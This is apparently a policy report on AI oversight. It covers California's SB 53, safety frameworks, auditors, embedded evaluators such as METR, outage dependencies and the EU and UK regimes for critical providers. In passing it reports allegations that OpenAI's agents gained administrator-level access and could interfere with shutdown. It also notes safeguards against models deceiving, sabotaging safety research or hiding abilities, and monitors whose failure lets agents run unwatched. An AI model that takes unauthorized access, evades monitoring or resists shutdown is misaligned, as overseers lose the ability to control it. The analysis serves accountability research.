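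Developers also need to keep old versions of their frameworks online so that readers can check what changed. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a change log describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the log against them. A short amendment to SB 53 could require every developer to keep old versions available.

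The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, because of this rating, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that the company had released it without them.

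OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had found no such autonomy in this model, based on its tests and the views of its internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

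OpenAI's defence is weakest on timing. A promise doesn't constrain a company much if the company can explain what the promise meant in the same document that reports whether it was kept. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly. Some might respond by promising less, but they would have to publish and justify the change. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public enforcement action over the release.

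### False statements, fines and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also prohibits large developers from misrepresenting how well they follow their frameworks. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, lists truthfulness among the duties that took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the state has to prove more than a mistake.

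The Attorney General enforces these rules, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* notes. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about 18 hours of sales for the smallest developer that counts as large, and less time for a bigger one. The total could still be substantial if each day or each statement counted as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as one violation of a framework.

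Penalising companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to make vague promises. Either this incentive or competitive pressure could explain Zhu's finding that most changes weaken commitments, and the study can't separate the two. A minimum standard for what a framework must promise would reduce the advantage of being vague.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows another way to punish false assurances. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading because it failed to follow its own internal policies. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusation as one of deceptive safety claims. If the allegations are true, the assurances might also violate SB 53. The state probably sued under older laws partly because unfair-competition law covers misleading business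 statements of any kind, so the state doesn't have to connect them to a risk of mass casualties. Courts can therefore use general consumer law to help check whether companies' assurances are true, provided that the companies have made specific statements.

Employees are often best placed to discover that a developer's statement is false. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with power to act about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish an anonymised yearly summary of whistleblower reports.

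These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who discovers that a test environment is connected to the internet may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. Employees outside the covered roles therefore lack protection under these laws when they report dangerous conduct that is legal, and the rules are so limited that much dangerous conduct is legal. Employees also consider more than the formal policy when deciding whether to report a concern. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

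### Auditors and who pays them

Auditors can look for false statements systematically, without waiting for an employee to come forward. Illinois has enacted a yearly audit requirement, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act proposed licensed independent verifiers and annual audits for "very large" developers. Licensing would let the government exclude firms that lack the right expertise and remove those that do poor work. It would do less to address the concern of Fiefia's colleagues about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, unless the rules also covered selection and payment.

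There is good experimental evidence that auditors' independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported dirty plants as clean. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random group of plants. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and engineers repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

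AI regulators could easily copy the first two changes by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors themselves. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney emissions, because there may be no agreed procedure for deciding whether a model would try to escape supervision. A second team could still rerun a sample of tests on the same version of the model and check that the developer had counted the failures correctly. Even with random assignment, the same auditors would repeatedly get the same clients, because there are only a handful of large developers and few qualified audit firms.

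### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to give chosen outsiders much deeper access than any American law requires. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members and uses company equipment and office space. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

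Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information, but METR may then tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some safety information would help attackers or competitors, but that it can let an outsider read the evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion.

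One of the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

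Readers can do little to check that estimate. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have better reason than before to believe the conclusion, because someone outside the company has seen the data, but they learn little about how METR reached it.

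Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of its models. It also publicly disagreed with the company about whether the models might have crossed an early warning threshold, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to do.

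A stronger objection is that embedded evaluators lack the authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them. Bank supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank can't send them away. METR depends on Anthropic's continued agreement for access to the information it needs. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out owning its shares or depending on it financially, but no rule can remove an evaluator's dependence on the company's consent when access is by invitation.

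OpenAI announced its own version in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. An assessor can refuse to delay, but may find that hard if it hopes to be invited back. A delay would do the most damage just before a release, when customers and officials could still act on the findings.

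With four assessors, one organisation's blind spot is less likely to go unnoticed, but METR is an assessor at both companies, and the supply of qualified people is small. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. To make these arrangements last, a legislature could require large developers to admit an evaluator whom they can't dismiss without the state's consent. It could also have a public official review disputed redactions.

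### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Even a complete, informative and true report may change nothing if nobody acts on it. SB 53 is too new to provide evidence about this, but researchers have studied disclosure laws in other industries.

The most encouraging result comes from mining. In 2010, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records. The mine-safety regulator already published these records online, so the law only added them to reports that investors read. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the affected mines with mines whose owners didn't file such reports. Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about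 0.9 per cent. The study also found signs that pressure from the stock market contributed.

The finding suggests that putting safety information in front of people with power over a company can improve its conduct, even if the information is already public. Investors in AI developers could have the same influence. But mine-safety records count events such as citations, which government inspectors write, so investors can easily compare mines. AI developers write their own safety reports, which contain almost nothing that investors could compare in this way. The 11 and 13 per cent figures are therefore better treated as evidence of what disclosure can achieve with good data than as a forecast for SB 53.

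Disclosure can do harm, as it appears to have done in hospitals. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. After publication began, the patients who received bypasses in the two states were healthier on average before surgery, judging by their hospital spending in the year before treatment, which fell by roughly 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. Surgeons and hospitals had apparently become more reluctant to operate on people likely to damage their scores. The total number of operations rose, but the sickest patients did worse and overall costs went up.

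Supporters of report cards point out that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. Some of that improvement was probably real. But the adjustment accounts only for conditions that the hospital records, and a surgeon examining a patient may notice other signs of risk.

An AI developer has more control over its results than a surgeon does, because it chooses the tests, the version of the model and which results to report. Developers have limited reason to exploit this control now, since most published results can't be compared. They will have more reason if regulators introduce standard tests and publish the scores side by side, which regulators need to do for the reports to be useful. Mine owners had less room to manipulate their records because inspectors decided which violations to write down. For AI, an outside evaluator could choose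 some of the tests, keep them secret beforehand, and report any that the developer refused to run.

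## What an infrastructure dependency is, and how shared ones fail

The safety reports described so far cover models and the companies that train them, but not where the models run or which other services run there. A deployment is a model in use, together with the machines and services that run it. An infrastructure dependency is a provider or facility whose failure or withdrawal would stop, degrade or endanger a deployment. If several deployments depend on the same facility, its failure can stop them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

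### Measuring dependence

Banks outsource much of their computing, so financial regulators have worked on this problem longer than AI legislators have. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, suggests indicators for four properties of outside AI providers. The last column of the table below gives one simple way to measure each property.

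| Property | Meaning | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How much harm follows if the service stops | Hours until the customer's essential work stops |
| Concentration | How far a market relies on a few providers | The largest host's share of all AI services |
| Substitutability | How quickly and completely a customer could replace the provider | Time taken to switch in a rehearsal, and the share of work the replacement can handle |
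| Systemic relevance | Whether a failure would do damage well beyond the direct customers | Number of essential services that would stop together |

How critical a dependency is depends on how the customer uses it. If the model behind an insurer's claims assistant stops working, staff can read the claims themselves for a day. If the same model decides whether a traveller abroad is covered for emergency surgery, an hour's outage may be too long. The company hosting the model usually can't tell these uses apart.

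Concentration can be low among AI services but high among the cloud providers that host them. Suppose ten services each have 10% of the market. A standard index of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, which gives 10 × 10² = 1,000. If six of the services run on one cloud and the other four each run on a different one, the index for clouds is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

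The Financial Stability Board also highlights vertical integration, where one company provides both models and the computers they run on. This makes substitution harder than it looks. A bank that replaces Google's Gemini with Anthropic's Claude still depends on Google's computers if it buys Claude through Google's cloud.

Officials have little data on these dependencies. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many of the authorities asked financial firms whether they used outside AI models, but only a few asked how critical those uses were, and only a few looked at concentration in the supply chain. At the time, firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical work, so the Board was mostly preparing for a risk it expected to grow.

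### Technical dependencies

A deployment has a technical dependency on a machine, building, network or power supply if it stops working properly when that component fails. On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure provider's software extended routine network maintenance to more devices than intended, disrupting OpenAI's services (OpenAI, 2026). Some of these devices carried traffic in and out of the provider's regions, so requests between OpenAI's own services timed out. Engineers moved traffic elsewhere and the provider reversed the change, but the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a site) then switched on and dropped more traffic. Full recovery took almost seven hours.

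OpenAI described the provider's mistake in detail but didn't name the provider, so a customer with a second AI service as a backup couldn't tell whether that service relied on the same provider.

Customers can't work out the cause from the symptoms either. According to OpenAI (2026), cloud maintenance four days earlier had cut capacity in one region and disrupted ChatGPT for about an hour. Two days after the long outage, services failed again, this time because of what OpenAI described as an incompatible change to its own configuration. Users saw much the same errors each time.

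The network edge, run by content-delivery companies such as Cloudflare, is another shared layer. In November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file used to detect bots (Tauschek, 2026, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*). Cloudflare's systems sent the file to machines around the world, where it crashed the software that handled traffic. ChatGPT and Claude became hard to reach, although nothing was wrong with either model. Having machines in many countries didn't help, because they all received the same file.

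Some dependencies are indirect. In June 2025, a faulty policy update at Google Cloud caused errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed, because a storage system they used relied partly on Google. A customer that had bought from both companies to guard against outages could have lost both services at once, and its contracts wouldn't have shown the connection.

A common cause can also affect the power supplies of many data centres at once. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The backup supplies worked. The centres had different owners, but they switched together because their protective equipment responded to the disturbance in the same way.

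### Contractual and financial dependencies

A supplier can also withdraw a facility that is working properly. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now runs its Grok models under the name SpaceXAI. According to SpaceX's share-offering prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

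The first site, now usually called Colossus 1, is in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes SpaceXAI as the owner of its chips and Anthropic as the user. The site has computing power equivalent to an estimated 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and its computing equipment can draw 340 megawatts. A customer would struggle to find that much spare capacity elsewhere in 90 days, so the contract as written protects Anthropic much less than its three-year term suggests. But SpaceX has a strong reason not to use the clause lightly, because it would lose a tenant paying $15 billion a year.

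Musk has suggested another reason for ending the arrangement. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "We reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a tenant's AI harms humanity. Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The post doesn't show that the contract includes such a right, but with a 90-day exit clause, SpaceX could leave without proving harm.

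Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, adds a technical reason for the lease, citing Bloomberg. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the site had an ageing network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations. These are serious problems for a large training run, in which thousands of chips must keep exchanging results and the slowest holds up the rest. They matter less for inference, because a small group of similar chips can answer each request without waiting for the others. A data center can therefore be a good substitute for inference even if it is a poor one for training.

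Financial dependencies fail more slowly. A data-centre company may borrow heavily to buy chips, use the chips as security and plan to repay the loan from its tenants' rent. If the rent stops, the company may default, and its lenders can then try to seize the chips or force a sale. In an American bankruptcy, the court can also let the company drop contracts that lose money. In either case, even tenants who have paid every bill may need to find another host.

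This has happened on a smaller scale in cryptocurrency. Core Scientific, which hosted machines for bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. Among its problems was a dispute over electricity costs with Celsius, a customer that was itself bankrupt. The following month the two agreed to switch off more than 37,000 of Celsius's machines. The data centres kept operating and Core Scientific later recovered, so a host's bankruptcy doesn't necessarily mean an outage for every customer, but it does make their service depend on negotiations that most of them know nothing about.

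A developer and its cloud providers can also get into financial trouble together. Anthropic has committed to large cloud payments, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A fall in demand could strain the finances of the developer, its cloud providers and their lenders within the same few months.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

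On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half of each other. The times below are Pacific (UTC−7).

| Service | Errors began | Resolved | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue", not described further |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at the Memphis "compute center"; no explanation of what failed there |
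| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17; further errors followed |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but its own figures show Claude failing seven minutes earlier. Status pages often record when staff noticed a problem, so a seven-minute gap is not reliable evidence of which service failed first. For example, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record, starts the incident at 7:58, 15 minutes after the routing error began.

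SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that Musk promised corrective action and that Anthropic had not said whether its problems were related to Memphis.

Many people suspected a large cloud or network company of causing the outages. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's public records list no incident.

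SpaceXAI's statement establishes that the Memphis outage took down Grok and affected at least one other company renting computers there, but not that this company was Anthropic. Nobody has shown a common cause for all three outages, and *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) found no public confirmation of one. OpenAI later added a write-up to its status page, but Anthropic and SpaceXAI don't appear to have published post-mortems.

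The case for a link between Claude and Memphis is still fairly good. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk said in May that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. An outage that stopped Grok may therefore have affected Colossus 2, equipment serving both sites, or some part of Colossus 1 that still ran Grok. Any of these could have affected Claude, since Anthropic had capacity at both sites.

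The timing also favours a link. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives Anthropic's reported uptime for claude.ai as 99.4 per cent over 90 days, or about 13 hours of downtime. If the average outage lasted an hour, there would have been 13 of them. The chance that one would start within ten minutes of any given moment is then

13 × 20 minutes / 129,600 minutes ≈ 0.2 per cent

Outages cluster in American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes, so the real figure might be nearer 1 per cent. Coincidence is therefore a weak explanation, but still worth considering, because people do this calculation only after a striking coincidence. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the fault could have been in its own software. On balance, Memphis probably contributed to Claude's outage.

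There is much less reason to connect ChatGPT's failure to Memphis. It began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a separate, specific cause. Some observers suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. Overload can spread this way even between services that share no facility. Suppose three services of equal size each run at 80 per cent of capacity. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each faces demand equal to 120 per cent of its capacity. Automatic retries add to the load, because software that gets an error often sends the same request again. A surge of users wouldn't by itself explain a routing error on 3 September. It might explain the errors that followed the fix, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

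### The arithmetic of a backup

A hospital or bank might buy two AI services so that each can replace the other. Whether that works depends less on how often each fails than on how often they fail together. Suppose each is down 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the customer can expect to be without both services for about 13 minutes a year.

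Now suppose that 0.3 points of each service's 0.5 per cent come from one shared facility, whose failure always stops both. The remaining 0.2 points come from unrelated causes. If u is the share of time each service is down, and c the share caused by the facility, then

chance that both are down ≈ c + (u − c)²

With these figures the result is 0.003 + 0.002², or 0.003004. That is about 26 hours a year, 120 times as long as in the independent case, and almost all of it comes from the shared facility.

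| Downtime caused by the shared facility | Each service down per year | Both down per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 hours | 13 minutes |
| 0.01 points | 44 hours | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 0.1 points | 44 hours | 9 hours |
| 0.3 points | 44 hours | 26 hours |
| 0.5 points | 44 hours | 44 hours |

Even a small overlap causes most of the time when both services are down together. In the second row, the shared facility accounts for only a fiftieth of each service's downtime, yet both services are down together for five times as long as they would be with no sharing. The total downtime in the example is realistic. Notebookcheck gives OpenAI's uptime figure for ChatGPT as 99.64 per cent, so the two real services are on either side of the assumed 99.5 per cent.

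The uptime figures are the same in every row, so the customer can't use them to tell which row applies, and its contracts may not name the hosts. Experience helps only if the shared facility fails often. If the 26 hours came as two-hour outages, the customer would see about 13 a year and soon become suspicious. But if they came as one outage of five and a half days every five years, the customer would probably see nothing wrong for the first year or two. During that time both services would show about 99.8 per cent uptime, and the backup would look more reliable than it was because the shared failure hadn't happened yet.

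A single joint outage doesn't show whether two services share a dependency either. If two independent services each have two-hour outages, those that coincide will overlap for an hour on average. One such overlap about every four and a half years would produce 13 minutes of joint downtime a year. A customer who lost both Claude and ChatGPT on 3 September may have seen one of these rare coincidences. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that when providers fail together with no clear cause, businesses "cannot accurately assess systemic risk". The risk can also change without the customer doing anything. The Memphis sites weren't part of Claude's supply chain until Anthropic signed the May lease.

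Tauschek sensibly advises businesses to map the full chain for each important use, including the cloud, region, network edge, log-in provider and data store. But they can map only what their suppliers tell them. To estimate c, a customer or regulator needs more than providers' names. They also need to know roughly how much of each service depends on the shared facility and how well the developer has tested its alternatives. For example, if both services use the same data centre but one can move all its traffic elsewhere within a minute, the shared part of the downtime is close to zero.

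### When dependence affects safety

So far, the harm has been the loss of a useful service. A host can also affect whether a model is secure and whether anyone can stop it.

If a model runs on machines in another company's building, that company's staff may have physical access to equipment that holds the weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage. Some newer chips can also hide their memory from the host's software while they compute, a technique called confidential computing. These protections reduce the need to trust the host, but a determined insider with physical access and plenty of time is still a threat. Running the same model at five companies instead of one gives a developer more protection against outages but adds four more places where the weights must be protected.

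Shutting down a model may also require the host's help. Normally the developer stops it with its own management software. But California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's infrastructure, and agents with that access might be able to interfere with an ordinary shutdown. The data-centre operator could still disconnect the machines from the network or cut their power if its controls were separate from the developer's. Its staff would need to know which machines to disconnect and whose instructions to accept, including outside working hours. A shutdown could also interrupt other customers' work if it ran on the same equipment.

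One advantage of concentration is that a model running at one site is easier to stop than copies spread across twenty, though it is also easier to shut down for bad reasons. None of these arrangements would help much with stolen weights, because a thief would rent machines under another name, probably from a company the developer had never dealt with.

The programs that monitor a model can share its dependencies too. Suppose instead that a company's agents run in one data centre and their monitor runs in another. If the monitor's site fails, the company's software has to either stop the agents or let them continue unmonitored. Stopping them turns a monitoring failure into a service outage, which gives engineers a reason to configure the software to let the agents continue.

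## Existing rules that make companies name their providers

The frontier AI laws don't require developers to name the companies that host their models, but other laws make businesses identify their suppliers. European banks must file lists of their technology providers, and companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the contracts they depend on. Software makers in the EU will soon have to list the components in their products. In 2023, the US government ordered the owners of large computing clusters to report them. None of these rules was meant to map the supply chains of AI services, and each leaves out something that a customer or regulator would need to know.

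### The European register

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for computing and communications services. National supervisors collect the registers every year and pass them to the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) prescribes the form, a set of fifteen linked tables. These are the main fields:

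| Subject | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Contract | Yearly cost, start and end dates, governing law, and how many days' notice each side must give |
| Provider | A standard company identifier, the country of its headquarters, and its ultimate parent |
| Data | Countries where the provider stores and processes data, and how sensitive the data is |
| Business function | Whether it is critical or important, how many hours the firm allows for restoring it, and the impact of losing it |
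| Reliance and exit | How far the function relies on the service, how hard the provider would be to replace, the date of the last audit, and whether the firm has an exit plan and an alternative provider |
| Supply chain | Each subcontractor's place in the chain and the company it supplies |

The register traces subcontractors by rank. A provider with a direct contract has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. Suppose a German insurer buys its claims assistant from a software company, which pays a developer for access to a model. The developer rents machines from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider leases the building. The insurer would record this chain:

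| Rank | Provider | Company it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software company | The insurer |
| 2 | Model developer | Software company |
| 3 | Cloud provider | Model developer |
| 4 | Data-centre landlord | Cloud provider |

Every company in the chain has a standard identifier, so supervisors can match entries across thousands of registers. If the insurer keeps a second assistant as a backup, it can check whether both chains include the same cloud provider. Supervisors can run the same check on the whole market, which no single firm could do.

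For AI, the main gap is that firms record subcontractors only for services that support a critical or important function, and only those subcontractors whose failure would impair the security or continuity of the service. An insurer that considers its claims assistant a convenience would record only the software company. Financial firms appeared to make little use of generative AI for critical work in 2025, so most AI supply chains are probably missing from the registers.

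The registers also contain less detail further down the chain. Firms report notice periods for their own contracts but not for those between a provider and its subcontractors. A European bank that bought Claude directly from Anthropic would record how quickly Anthropic could end the service, but its register has no field for SpaceX's right to end Anthropic's lease. Firms report locations only by country, so data centres in Memphis and Virginia both appear as "US". Two services in the same building would look no more connected than two a thousand miles apart, unless the firm had also named the same landlord for both.

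Firms choose from 19 types of service, ranging from project management to cloud software, but none is specific to AI. One bank might file access to a model under cloud software while another files it under data analysis. Supervisors can instead search for companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI by name. That doesn't work for Google, because an entry for Google could refer to its Gemini models or to ordinary file storage.

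### How good the data is

The European authorities held a trial run of the registers in 2024, and 1,039 firms took part. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* reports that 947 of the registers were sound enough to analyse. Only 6.5 per cent of these, or about 62, passed every quality check. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, and the other half, more than 400 registers, failed five or more. Missing mandatory information accounted for 86 per cent of the errors.

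These figures exaggerate the problem, because the authorities had told firms to do their best and allowed them to leave mandatory fields empty. Firms have had to fill in those fields since reporting became compulsory in 2025, so the results have probably improved.

But supply chain records are unusually sensitive to missing data. If a firm records each provider correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four providers in the insurer's chain right 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4). To find that two such services share a landlord, supervisors need both chains to be complete, which happens only 43 per cent of the time (0.9^8). They can fill some gaps by comparing registers, since ten insurers that use the same assistant should all report the same chain. This won't help if the software company didn't tell any of the ten who hosts the model.

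### Who counts as critical

Supervisors use the registers to decide which technology companies to oversee directly. According to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA), supervisors started with data from the registers, then assessed each provider and let those they had provisionally chosen respond. DORA sets four criteria: the effect of a provider's failure on financial stability, the importance of the firms that use it, how much those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

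The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a mixture of cloud, data-centre, network and financial technology companies. The list has 19 names:

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
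| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |

Insurance Journal (2025) explained that regulators were worried about an outage at a provider that many banks use. The list happened to come out on the same day as the Cloudflare outage that disrupted ChatGPT and Claude, but Cloudflare is not on it.

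Neither is any company whose main business is developing AI models, though Google and Microsoft both develop models and run clouds. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but he gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reports that AI developers could eventually come under direct oversight.

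Designation would give officials much better information than the registers do. The lead overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a provider withholds information, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. An overseer of Anthropic could ask which sites serve European banks and how much traffic each site could take over from the others.

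Overseers have less power outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. An overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the provider consents and that country's authorities don't object. A stronger but indirect threat is that national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a provider that ignores a recommendation, although this could cause the disruption they want to prevent.

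### The British alternative

A 2023 law lets the UK Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure might "threaten the stability of, or confidence in," the financial system (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector*, 2025). The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, each through a British or European subsidiary. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported five more on 17 November. They are BlackRock, Bloomberg and three providers of payment and other financial technology (Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3).

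None of the nine is mainly an AI developer. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended using the regime for AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. After the July designations, the committee added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

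Under the British regime, regulators get information about supply chains from the designated company itself. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) notes that the regulators' rules set outcomes that these companies must achieve. Under one rule, a company has a year from designation to map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each service that matters to the financial system. It must also assess its own compliance every year. When the regulators published the rules, Claims Journal (2024) reported that they could check the company's information by ordering section 166 reports, which collect information from inside a firm.

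This would suit AI developers better than the European register. A developer knows which sites it uses, while an insurer three contracts away has to ask. Regulators would also get one complete map instead of hundreds of partial ones. But they would get it only after deciding that a company is critical, and they need some evidence to decide that. Regulators could sensibly use registers from customers to find the important providers, then require those providers to map their own dependencies. British regulators have been moving in this direction since December 2024, when they proposed that financial firms file yearly registers of their most important suppliers.

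Both regimes are limited to finance. Hospitals, airlines and government departments may depend on the same models, but they don't file DORA registers, and the Treasury's test considers only the financial system. British oversight covers only a provider's systemic services to financial firms. Financial supervisors' other information on AI is even patchier. Most of the data collections the Financial Stability Board found in 2025 were voluntary and irregular, and the authorities had no common definition of AI.

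### What Anthropic told investors

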